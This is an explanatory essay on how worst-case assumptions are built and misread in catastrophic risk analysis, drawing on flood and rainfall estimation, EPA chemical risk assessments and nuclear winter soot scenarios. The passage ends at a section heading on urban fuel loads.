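# Worst-case assumptions in the analysis of catastrophic risk

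## What a worst case is and what it is used for

A worst case is the most severe outcome that an analyst includes when studying a danger. Engineers use worst cases to check dams, governments use them to plan for epidemics and blackouts, and scientists use them to explore the effects of nuclear war or very high greenhouse gas emissions. Much of this work is routine, but it becomes contentious when an analyst's model assumes that a rare event will happen, when readers treat the result as a prediction, or when people defend that assumption as prudent.

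A hypothetical town of 20,000 people lies on a river, a few kilometres downstream of a dam. The largest flood recorded by the town's gauge peaked at 400 cubic metres per second. A hydrologist calculates that a flood would peak at 900 cubic metres per second if a storm recorded two valleys away stalled over the town's hills after a wet month. Within a year, four groups use that figure. A developer's consultant cites it as the most the river can ever carry. The dam's engineers run it through a model of the spillway, the channel that lets surplus water past the dam. The council adopts it as the flood its evacuation plan must cope with. The local newspaper prints it under a headline saying the flood is coming.

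### One flood, four claims

The consultant is using the flood as an upper bound. This is a strong claim because it means that a flood of 901 cannot happen. No record of past floods, however long, could establish that. It would take a physical argument that no more rain can fall or that no more water can come down the valley.

American engineers have used a supposed upper bound on rainfall, called probable maximum precipitation, for more than 75 years. The standard definition is the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. The National Academies report *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) finds no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and notes that storms have exceeded past estimates of the "maximum". It attributes part of the confusion to the use of one term for both a limit in nature and the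 procedure for calculating it. The report proposes redefining the quantity as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded. *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems* (Mure-Ravaud, 2026) points out that the new definition drops the assumption of an absolute bound.

The dam's engineers can ignore that argument. They want to know whether the spillway can handle 900 cubic metres per second, and their evidence concerns gates, concrete and the behaviour of water. Their answer doesn't depend on how likely such a flood is. They could even test the dam against a flood larger than the river could produce. They would learn something useful if the dam passed, but little about whether the town is safe if it failed.

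For the council, 900 is a planning target, chosen by deciding how much to prepare for. That decision depends on how likely the flood is, what boats and shelters cost, who would suffer without them, and how much risk the townspeople will accept. Two towns on identical rivers could reasonably choose different targets. The National Academies committee faced the same problem on a national scale. It roughly estimated that the annual chance of exceeding current estimates of maximum rainfall is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If engineers built all of them to the 1-in-10,000 standard, about two would fail catastrophically in an average year, which the committee thought society would probably not accept. Hydrologists can estimate the failure rate, but they can't determine from hydrology what rate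 people ought to tolerate, and the committee asked federal and state agencies to work that out.

The newspaper has turned the flood into a forecast. A forecast needs a probability and a period of time, and the hydrologist gave neither.

A figure can therefore suit one of these uses and be wrong for another. *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* calculates very large possible floods for rivers across the continent. It recommends these values for civil protection exercises and for testing the safety of very large dams, but considers them too large for most flood defences, because the protection would cost more than it was worth.

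### Conceivable, credible and reasonable

Three terms distinguish worst cases by how extreme they are. The worst conceivable case is the worst that anyone can describe without contradicting known physics. For the town, it might be the great storm, with the dam bursting at its peak, at night, while fallen trees jam the bridges and the telephones are dead. This case has no limit, since someone can always add another misfortune. The worst credible case is the worst that the analyst can support with evidence that it could happen, such as a past storm of that size in a similar valley. A reasonable worst case is a severe but credible version that planners choose after setting aside the most extreme ones. British planners, for instance, use what the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls "the worst plausible version of a risk".

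"Plausible" here means having a non-negligible chance of occurring, and someone has to decide what counts as negligible. One analyst may set the threshold at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, and both will call their worst case plausible. Curry (2024), in *What's The Worst Case?*, a chapter on worst-case climate scenarios, describes judging their plausibility as a substantial challenge.

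Estimates of maximum rainfall show how much a worst case depends on what the analyst considers possible. Engineers collect the largest storms on record, scale each one up to allow for moister air, move it on the map to the river basin they are studying, and take the largest result. Moving the storm usually matters most, and it rests on judgement. In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, as measured in a mason jar. According to the National Academies committee, estimates of maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on how far from Smethport an engineer thinks that storm could have occurred. A century ago, engineers in Ohio left out a huge North Carolina storm of 1916 because they believed that storms of its kind could not cross the mountains. The committee calls that decision reasonable, but it was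 still a judgement, and the estimated maximum for the basin depended on it.

Mure-Ravaud would use weather models for part of this judgement. The analyst takes many slightly different forecasts of one real storm and marks everywhere that the simulated rain falls. If no forecast brings the storm to the basin, the analyst has no physical justification for moving it there. But the marked area grows as the analyst adds forecasts, so the worst case still depends partly on how many are run.

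More often the limit depends on which past events the analyst consulted. In July 2021, floods on tributaries of the Rhine and on rivers in the Low Countries killed almost 200 people, with flows up to four times the highest on the region's records. *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* tested whether a wider search would have helped. For each of 510 recent floods that had been surprising locally, the researchers found similar rivers elsewhere in Europe and drew a curve above the largest floods seen on those rivers up to the year before. In 95.5% of cases, the flood fell below the curve. The 2021 peak on the Ahr, a German river that flooded disastrously, was only about half of what the curve allowed. The other 4.5% of floods exceeded even the limit based on rivers across the continent, so a wider search can still set the worst case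 too low.

Looking further back would also have helped on the Ahr. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) cites extreme floods there in 1804 and 1910. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the official hazard assessments had used only gauge records, which began in the second half of the twentieth century. It was reporting on a study of the valley's sediments, which found traces of both floods and of an earlier one that nobody had identified.

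In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz uses the term "verificationist fallacy" for the step from "nobody has shown this to be possible" to "this is impossible". His example is a range for future sea level published in 2001 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The range came from models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so it omitted higher outcomes that nobody had ruled out. Betz also warns against the reverse mistake of accepting an outcome as possible just because a model produced it. Models contain simplifications known to be false, so they can produce outcomes that could never occur. A frightening result shows a real possibility only if the model and its inputs are together consistent with what scientists know. An analyst can therefore go beyond what is possible without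 noticing. The hydrologist's figure of 900 combines a severe storm with soaked ground, and overstatement grows when an analyst combines several such pessimistic values.

### Conditional estimates and forecasts

A conditional estimate describes what would happen under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. An example is "If the river reaches 900 cubic metres per second, the market square will be under two metres of water." The estimate can be true even if the town never floods. Without the "if" clause, it would be a forecast that the square will flood.

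Official planners try to distinguish a scenario's severity from its likelihood by scoring them separately. In its 2026 guide, the UK government assumes, for planning purposes, a pandemic in which half the population falls ill, while acknowledging that the true share could be higher or lower. It puts the likelihood at between 5% and 25% over five years. A headline saying that half of Britain will fall ill would leave out that likelihood. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) warns that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

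People also forget that optimistic estimates depend on their assumptions. Betz describes a 2015 German audit that put the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations at between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the assumptions. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion. The responsible minister read the audit as showing that the reserves were sufficient, which was true only near the bottom of the range. Betz objects that anyone who may pick just one scenario from a wide enough range can justify almost any policy. Picking the worst case and then ignoring the other scenarios is the same mistake.

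Researchers disagree about how much a single simulation supports, even when it is quoted accurately. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* distinguishes a probabilistic reading, on which a model's result bears on how likely an outcome is, from a possibilistic one, on which it shows only that the outcome is a real possibility. Climate scientists commonly use the probabilistic reading, which much of the critical literature rejects. On either reading, a simulation that assumes an extreme event cannot show how often the event occurs, because the analyst put it there.

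### Rare and unprecedented

An unprecedented event may be missing from the record because it is rare, meaning that it has a low probability, or because the record is short. The distinction between rare and unprecedented matters because people often defend or dismiss a worst case by saying that nothing like it has ever happened.

In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) used a climate model to simulate more than a hundred times as many winters as had been observed since 1981. They checked that the simulated rainfall was distributed like the observed rainfall, then counted the months that beat the record. The chance of a new monthly record in south-east England was 7% in any one winter. If winters are independent, the chance over ten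 years is slightly more than even. The chance that at least one of four English regions would break a record in a given winter was 34%. On these figures, the country should expect unprecedented rainfall fairly soon. The researchers say the estimates may be overconfident because they come from a single climate model.

By contrast, Kelder and colleagues report that Oxford's wettest month since measurements began in 1767 is still September 1774, which was about 15% wetter than any other. Rain that heavy has a precedent but is still very rare. A low record may also just reflect good luck. *Precipitation disaster hotspots depend on historical climate variability* finds that record-breaking rain is most likely in regions with mild past records and strong climate change, where experience gives the least warning.

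### Putting a number on the flood

Suppose the town's flood of 900 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in any year and would do £500 million of damage. To find the expected value of a choice, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Leaving smaller floods aside, the expected loss per year is

0.001 × £500 million + 0.999 × £0 = £500,000.

If a flood has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause £500 million of damage, the expected loss is £500,000 a year. A barrier that would prevent all the damage but costs £1 million a year is therefore not worth building, judged by expected value alone. Assuming that the flood is certain to happen every year raises the expected loss a thousandfold, to £500 million a year, and the barrier would then seem well worth building. But it is also a mistake to say that the flood will never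 happen, because the chance of at least one over fifty years is nearly 5%.

The calculation so far assumed that the figure of 1 in 1,000 was known. If the evidence supports anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss ranges from £5 million a year down to £50,000, and the barrier could be an excellent investment or a poor one. Analysts use the term deep uncertainty for cases where they cannot assign probabilities with reasonable confidence. The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where probabilities are available, from uncertainty, where they are not. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that many systems, including the global climate, involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, and that researchers therefore need a way to justify claims about what is merely possible. The thousandfold spread in the odds for America's maximum rainfall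 suggests that dam engineers are close to that position too.

Expected value gives little guidance there, so people turn to other rules. One is maximin, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is the precautionary principle, a family of principles under which serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has established that the harm will occur. Mild versions hold only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Stricter ones require the people who propose a risky activity to show that it is safe. No version makes the harm more probable, so a council that builds its barrier on precautionary grounds has no reason to tell residents to expect the flood.

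Unlike the newspaper, the dam's engineers could assume the flood without asking how often it comes. Studies of catastrophe often have both kinds of reader. They raise the questions of when an analyst may assume an unlikely event and what anyone may conclude from the result.

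## How a rare event becomes an assumption of a model

Analysts tend to start treating an unlikely event as certain gradually, through choices that look reasonable at the time and are often made by several people. Much of the evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals in the United States, where critics and defenders of official methods have argued since the 1980s about how much these methods overestimate risk.

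### Losing the "if"

Suppose the town's council asks what would happen if the spillway failed during the great flood. Four things have to go wrong within the next fifty years. A very large storm has to reach the region, which has a probability of 0.5. It has to stall over the town's hills, with a probability of 0.3 if it arrives. The ground has to be soaked already, with a probability of 0.3 if the storm stalls. Finally, a spillway gate has to jam, with a probability of 0.2 given everything else. The probability of all four is

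0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.009,

or 0.9%. None of the four steps is far-fetched, yet together they have a chance of about 1 in 110.

The engineer writes that if such a storm stalls over soaked hills and a gate jams, the water will reach the roof of the school. Whoever writes the summary shortens this to "if a gate jams in the flood, the water will reach the school roof". A reader who knows that gates jam in one in five such floods may now put the danger at 20%. The sentence on the councillor's slide is "the water will reach the school roof", which presents the outcome as certain. The calculated depth is the same in all three versions, and the engineer would not find an error in hydraulics in any of them.

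The multiplication works only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. A great flood carries trees and rubble, so a gate is more likely to jam during one than on an ordinary day. If the engineer had used an everyday jamming rate of 0.01, she would have got 0.045%, which is twenty times too low. The 0.9% also covers only this one sequence. Water could reach the school in other ways, and a full estimate would have to include them. People overlook those other ways when they dismiss the danger because one particular sequence is improbable. Estimates of the cooling after a nuclear war also depend on a chain of conditions, including whether cities burn and how high the smoke rises.

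### Filling a gap with a severe value

A model needs a number for every input, including those nobody has measured. GAO's *Superfund* (1995), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes this problem in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic-waste sites, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often had limited data on a site and so relied on assumptions. Analysts in that position often use a conservative assumption, a value chosen to err towards overstating harm. A National Academies volume attributes this partly to analysts' sense of responsibility, since wrongly telling people they are safe seems much worse than raising a false alarm.

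*The Perils of Prudence* (1986), by the Harvard economists Nichols and Zeckhauser, collects examples of worst-case assumptions from the EPA's cancer assessments. Assessors were likely to assume that hazardous waste lay near drinking wells and in soil that let it through easily. They assumed that factories would use new dyes for 40 years, although the average dye stayed in use for less than a third of that time. To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, they imagined someone who spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

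To apply a result from mice to people, a toxicologist has to decide which human dose is equivalent to the mouse's. Scaling the dose by body surface area gives an estimated risk about 13 times higher than scaling it by weight. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, experiments gave little basis for preferring either method, and the EPA chose surface area.

A high value can be a reasonable guess. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), a reply to the critics, the environmental health specialist Finkel separates gratuitous assumptions from those that reflect real ignorance. Assuming that the body absorbs all the dioxin in swallowed soil is gratuitous, because someone could measure how much stays bound to the soil. But suppose that two of fifty rats in an experiment develop tumours. The best estimate of their risk is 4%. If the true risk were 10%, about one such experiment in nine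 would still produce two tumours or fewer. The data are therefore compatible with the higher figure, and animal experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat until the doubt disappears.

A worst-case value can cause problems when someone copies it into another model without the reason for choosing it. For example, a planner who needs a smallpox transmission rate for a population that has stopped vaccinating may use one that an earlier planner picked because it was severe.

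### Letting one extreme case stand for all

Disasters leave better records than ordinary events, so an analyst looking for data often finds the extreme case first. The Smethport storm entered rainfall estimates for much of the eastern United States this way. That choice made sense because the engineers wanted a maximum, but it makes less sense when the analyst wants to know what usually happens. A model of nuclear war has this weakness if it assumes that every city would burn as Hiroshima did.

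Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss benzene, a carcinogen that escaped from chemical plants in several places. To estimate how much of it people breathed, the EPA used weather data from Pittsburgh, where by its own account the conditions that trap pollution near the ground are common. An industry critique used local weather data for each plant and concluded that the EPA's estimates were more than 50% too high on average. Industry had an interest in that conclusion, but using each plant's own weather is plainly the better method.

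The EPA also took its cancer estimates from whichever strain and sex of animal reacted most strongly. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that the overstatement then grows with the number of tests. If results scatter around the true value by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the highest of four results will typically be 2.7 times too high, and the highest of ten will be 4.5 times too high. A chemical can look more dangerous simply because it has been tested more. Finkel adds that a company has no reason to pay for another experiment if the agency will use the result only when it is worse than the existing ones.

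Finkel partly defends the practice. The EPA usually had only four groups to choose from, male and female rats and mice, and the most sensitive of these may still be less sensitive than humans. But he also gives an example of the practice going badly wrong. Some substances cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that other animals may lack, so the true risk to people from those substances could be zero.

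### Multiplying conservative values

Many estimates of harm are calculated by multiplying several factors together. The risk from a polluted well, for instance, depends on the concentration of the chemical, its potency, how much water people drink, and for how many years. If the analyst picks a high value for each factor, the overstatements multiply, which is called compounding conservatism. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's simplest example, an analyst doubles each of five independent factors and gets a result 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times too high.

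Analysts choose a high percentile more often than a doubled value. The 95th percentile of a quantity is the level it exceeds only 5% of the time. Suppose five independent factors each follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. Analysts often use this distribution for quantities that cannot fall below zero and are occasionally very high. Each factor has a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of its values lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

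The 95th percentile of one factor is e^1.645, or about 5.18. An analyst who multiplies five of these gets

5.18 × 5.18 × 5.18 × 5.18 × 5.18 ≈ 3,700

times the median of the product. To find the true 95th percentile, the analyst has to combine the factors' spreads first. On the logarithmic scale the variances add up to 5, so the standard deviation of the product is √5, or about 2.24. Its 95th percentile is

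e^(1.645 × 2.24) ≈ 40

times the median. The multiplied figure is more than ninety times higher than that. It lies near the 99.99th percentile, and the product exceeds it about once in 8,500 cases. The reason is that independent factors seldom all run high together.

Some critics made the result look even more extreme. They reasoned that if each of five factors has a 5% chance of being higher than assumed, the chance that the combined estimate is too low is 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel calls this close to sleight of hand because it counts only the cases where all five assumed values are too low. The estimate can also be too low when one factor exceeds its assumed value by enough to outweigh the rest. Finkel calculates that multiplying the 95th percentiles of three lognormal factors gives roughly the 99.8th percentile of the product, which leaves about a 1 in 500 chance that the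 true value is higher. But he compares this with the critics' 1 in 3 million, which is for five factors, so he overstates their error. Their method gives 1 in 8,000 for three factors.

The result changes a lot if the factors tend to rise and fall together. The table shows the effect for the same five factors when every pair of their logarithms has the same correlation.

| Correlation between each pair | True 95th percentile of the product, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the product exceeds 3,700 times the median |
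|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 17 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 40 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 1 in 330 |
| 0.5 | 580 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | 3,700 | 1 in 20 |

If the factors are perfectly correlated, there is no compounding, because whenever one reaches its 95th percentile, the others do too. In Finkel's example of positive correlation, an assessor who overlooks an indirect way in which a chemical reaches people may underestimate both its concentration and the number of people exposed. Correlation can also be negative. The more polluted a well is, the more likely someone is to notice and buy bottled water, a response that Nichols and Zeckhauser say most assessments ignored.

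Compounding also has less effect when one factor is much more uncertain than the rest. Suppose one factor has a log standard deviation of 2 and the other four have 0.25 each. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles then gives a figure that is less than five times the product's true 95th percentile and falls at about its 99th. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) gives the general relationship algebraically. If independent inputs are each set at percentile p, their product is at a higher percentile p′, and the gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the choice of p. Bogen also calls this effect "creeping safety".

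Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures the effect in two ways. The first is the ratio of the multiplied figure to the true figure at the same percentile, which is about 94 for the five equal, independent factors. The second is the percentile that the multiplied figure reaches, which is about the 99.99th for the same factors. Cullen applied both measures to five published simulations and found that conservatism compounded greatly in some and much less in others.

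Most of the practical evidence comes from toxic-waste sites. The EPA decided that, after a site's clean-up, no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed there should face a cancer risk above its goal. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) argues that the agency then issued instructions that combined so many conservative values that clean-ups would have to go much further. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) reports Burmaster and Harris's figures for children who swallow soil containing chloroform. New Jersey regulators used high values for three exposure factors and got a cancer risk of 8.3 in a million. Burmaster and Harris ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and multiplies them. The 95th percentile of the results was 0.95 in a million,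 almost nine times lower.

*Use of Monte Carlo simulation for human exposure assessment* (Smith, 1994) made the same comparison, with different results, at an industrial site where people drank and showered in water containing solvents. The EPA's standard method gave a figure for illnesses other than cancer between the 90th and 95th percentiles, about where the agency wanted it. The cancer figure was above the 95th. Smith, who worked for the EPA, judged the method reasonably protective in this case.

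The largest comparison covers 141 Superfund sites. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, found that the EPA's conservative values gave risks 27 times higher than average values did. This factor isn't comparable with the ninefold difference for chloroform, since a deliberately high estimate ought to exceed one made from averages. But the choice of values affected clean-up decisions, because with average values more than 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the agency could choose whether to act.

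Simulation cannot settle every question of this kind. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts had to choose between data from rats or mice, scaling by weight or surface area, and a linear or curved relation between dose and risk. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Scientists couldn't say which combination was best, so a simulation would have had no agreed probabilities to draw from. Under its standard procedure, the EPA would have chosen the most conservative option each time and ended up at the top of the range.

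### Turning an upper bound into the baseline

Even a very high estimate does little harm as long as everyone remembers that it is an upper bound. In the 1980s the EPA described its cancer estimates as a "plausible upper bound", meaning that the true risk was almost certainly no higher. Its staff acknowledged that the lower bound was usually zero. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the officials who made the decisions usually received only the upper bound and rarely saw the range or the most likely value.

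A short calculation shows how the label gets lost. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a chemical whose cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 on one set of assumptions and 1 in 10,000 on another, with scientists giving the lower figure a 90% chance of being right. If a million people are exposed, the upper bound implies 100 cancers. Weighting the two estimates by their probabilities gives

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.

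If an economist takes the upper bound from the assessment and writes that a ban would prevent 100 cancers, that figure becomes the baseline for measuring the ban's benefits, and the ban appears about five times as effective as the evidence suggests. The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, argues that policy choices hidden in risk assessments distort federal agencies' estimates of what regulation achieves. Defenders of caution share some of this concern. Finkel says that the EPA often failed to explain that its figures were upper bounds.

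The most likely value would also be a poor baseline. In this example it is 10 cancers, which leaves out the one-in-ten chance of 100. In climate research, many authors similarly relabeled the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

### When caution distorts priorities

If assessors exaggerated every danger by the same factor, officials could still tell which was worst. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that the exaggeration is uneven. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten. B therefore appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. An official who restricts B and lets manufacturers switch to A will cause more cancers.

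Worst-case assumptions can exaggerate a risk more when data about it are poor. Deaths in car accidents, for example, are well measured, which leaves little room to exaggerate. Assuming the worst about whatever is unknown will therefore rank the least understood dangers higher, whether or not they are the largest. It also exaggerates the risks of new products more than those of old ones, because nobody has yet measured how people use the new ones.

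Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate this with the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Opponents said that refiners would replace the lead with benzene. The agency based its estimate of the danger from benzene on workers who had breathed concentrations more than a thousand times higher than those outdoors, and assessors extrapolated in a straight line to the much lower exposures of the whole American population. The lead estimate covered only effects that researchers had observed at or near current levels of exposure. For heart disease, it counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them. Comparing the two estimates therefore meant comparing an upper bound on the harm from benzene with something near a lower bound on the harm from lead.

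The case shows how a ranking could go wrong, although here lead still came out far worse than benzene. The analysis suggested that cutting lead might prevent 5,000 cardiovascular deaths a year, while benzene from service stations would cause fewer than four cancers a year. Further work indicated that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions anyway.

They propose that scientists attach probabilities to the different estimates and that officials use the expected value. Suppose that chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, while chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone comparing upper bounds would choose A. But the expected risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A.

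Finkel concedes that worst-case assumptions can distort the ranking of risks. He describes a rule that assessors should assume the most exposed person at every waste site lives at the edge of the property. At one site somebody does live there, but at another the nearest house is hundreds of yards away. An official might then unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1-in-10 chance of being too low with one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance. But Finkel doubts that averages would fix the problem, because rankings of uncertain risks go wrong with central estimates too. He would rather show officials the full range of uncertainty, including the uncertainty in how two risks compare. He also objects that the weights used to average rival theories would be opinions, and could hide a policy choice just as well as a worst-case assumption does.

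### When a cautious estimate is still too low

Finkel's more basic reply is that an assessment full of conservative assumptions can still understate the danger. Some assumptions only look conservative, such as estimating the effects of low doses by drawing a straight line down from the effects of high ones, which both critics and officials regarded as cautious. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a line drawn from high doses made the chemical look one-ninth as potent as a line drawn from low doses did. The body converts vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, and at high doses the enzymes that do this can't keep up, so extra exposure adds little further harm.

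Assessors also left out factors that raise risk. They counted the contaminated water that people drank but often ignored the vapour they breathed in the shower, which can matter more. They added up the risks of separate exposures, although asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that addition would predict. Finkel thinks the most serious omission may be that assessors treated everyone as equally susceptible. His preliminary estimate was that 5% of people are about 25 times more susceptible to carcinogens than the average person. If so, even a risk estimate that is high enough for 95% of the population would be at least four times too low for the most susceptible 1%.

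A cautious percentile may also be less cautious than it sounds, because a few enormous values in a skewed distribution pull the mean far above the median. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a report on the EPA's methods, gives the example of a quantity that is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Its mean is 14 times its median, not far below the 90th percentile. When the five factors in the table are independent, the mean of their product is 12 times the median, and the multiplied figure of 3,700 is about 300 times the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean rises to 1,800 times the median, well above the true 95th percentile of 580, and the multiplied figure is only about twice the mean. An analyst who assumes independence without checking may therefore be wrong about whether the estimate is absurdly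 high or just somewhat cautious.

The percentiles depend on how accurately experts judge their own uncertainty. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared past measurements and forecasts with later values and found that experts had underestimated their margins of error. If the stated range is too narrow, the true value will exceed the supposed 95th percentile more than 5% of the time.

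The best test would compare predictions with what happened to people, but that is rarely possible. Finkel cites a study by Allen, Crump and Shipp of about 23 substances for which researchers had data on both animals and humans. On average, the potency estimated from animals was about the same as that observed in people, with large errors in both directions. This counts against the claim that animal tests routinely exaggerate potency. Finkel recognises that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample leaves out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but have no known effect on people, where exaggeration would be greatest. The study also tests only potency, not the additional assumptions about wells, dyes and people who never go indoors.

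The dispute was still going fifteen years later, when a 2004 EPA staff paper summarised public comments on the agency's methods. The chemical industry complained that worst-case assumptions could overstate likely risks by several orders of magnitude. Other commenters said the agency understated risk because it studied chemicals one at a time, while people encounter many together. Both complaints could be true of the same assessment, and the method does not ensure that the two errors cancel out.

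## Firestorms in nuclear winter studies

Critics also accuse nuclear winter research of both exaggeration and understatement, sometimes in the same calculation. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight for years. For the ground to cool and crops to fail, enough warheads have to explode near places with a lot to burn, the fires have to merge and give off soot, and the soot has to rise above the rain and stay there. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and most climate studies of it assume that every detonation produces a firestorm.

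### How often firestorms have formed

In a firestorm, many fires merge beneath one column of rising hot air. The column draws in air from all sides, and these winds keep the fire from spreading outward while it burns nearly everything within its area. A conflagration instead spreads downwind along a front.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, lists four conditions for a firestorm, taken from a 1965 study. Each square metre of ground must hold at least 39 kilograms of combustible material, half the buildings must be alight at once, the wind must be below 3.6 metres per second, and the fire must cover more than 1.3 square kilometres. The figure of 39 kilograms is an estimate for Hiroshima, and nobody has established that a firestorm needs that much.

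Researchers generally agree that Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima had firestorms in the Second World War, and the review adds a smaller one at Darmstadt. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, report that incendiary bombing started more than 60 fires in that war. Firestorms therefore seem to have been unusual even when air forces set out to burn cities, but the number of firestorms depends on the definition. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, includes Tokyo among them, while the National Academies committee calls that fire a conflagration. The Office of Technology Assessment also found "no basis for estimating" the probability of a mass fire after a nuclear attack.

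Only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack. Hiroshima's firestorm covered almost 12 square kilometres, while the fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of that area. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, concludes that no firestorm developed at Nagasaki, probably because of the uneven terrain. Other explanations are that Nagasaki had less to burn and that gaps between buildings stopped the flames. A city on a plain would lack any protection that hills gave Nagasaki, but some modern cities might also avoid a firestorm if the cause was a shortage of fuel.

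One firestorm in two attacks is very little evidence. At the 95% confidence level, it is compatible with any probability of a firestorm from about 1% to 99%. Even that range applies only if modern cities would burn like those of 1945. The National Academies committee warns that they may not, because building materials, furniture and fire regulations have changed.

### Warheads and targets

In 1983 Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published a study of nuclear winter, which became known as TTAPS from their initials. Their main case was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with a total explosive power of 5,000 megatons, in which 20% of the targets were urban or industrial. They estimated the smoke by multiplying the area burned by the fuel on each square metre, the share of it that burns, and the smoke from each kilogram. For the suburbs and outer parts of cities, the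 calculation was

230,000 km² × 30 kg/m² × 0.5 × 0.034 ≈ 117 million tonnes.

City centres held more than three times as much fuel per square metre and burned completely, but they covered a much smaller area and produced only 14 million tonnes of smoke. Forests and other wild land added 80 million tonnes, and long-burning oil and gas about 15 million. The total was about 225 million tonnes. About 70 million tonnes of this was black carbon, the soot that absorbs sunlight. City fires produced 46 million tonnes of that soot, but only about 3.5 million tonnes of it reached the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather.

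The TTAPS team also modelled a 100-megaton war aimed entirely at cities. In the model, fires in the centres of about 100 cities cooled the land almost as much as the 5,000-megaton war did. This suggested that the number of cities on fire mattered far more than the size of the arsenal. Sagan publicised the findings widely in 1983 and argued that governments should plan for the worst.

Most recent studies use one of two amounts of soot, 5 or 150 teragrams (Tg, or millions of tonnes). The 5 Tg scenario dates from *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007). In it, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima, and all 100 hit cities. In the 150 Tg scenario, the United States and Russia fight a much larger war.

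The 2025 review criticises some earlier analyses for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals. It treats about half as more likely, because some weapons would be in reserve or under repair, others would be destroyed before launch, and the war might stop before either side had used everything. But this criticism doesn't apply to some of the best-known studies. According to the National Academies committee itself, the National Academies reports of 1975 and 1985 and a 2019 study of India and Pakistan by Toon and colleagues had already assumed half. The number of weapons in the world, however, has clearly fallen, from about 65,000 in 1985 to about 12,500 in 2023.

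The choice of targets makes a bigger difference to the 5 Tg scenario. For a war between regional powers, the committee proposed a baseline of 150 warheads, of which only 20 explode in or near cities. If each of those 20 produced as much soot as a bomb in the 5 Tg scenario, the total would be about 1 Tg. The committee assumed that armies would mainly attack military sites, but it gave its scenarios no probabilities and acknowledged that the number of warheads could be more than double or less than half the baseline. A government could also decide to attack 100 cities. The 5 Tg scenario therefore assumes a severe but physically possible war.

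### What there is to burn

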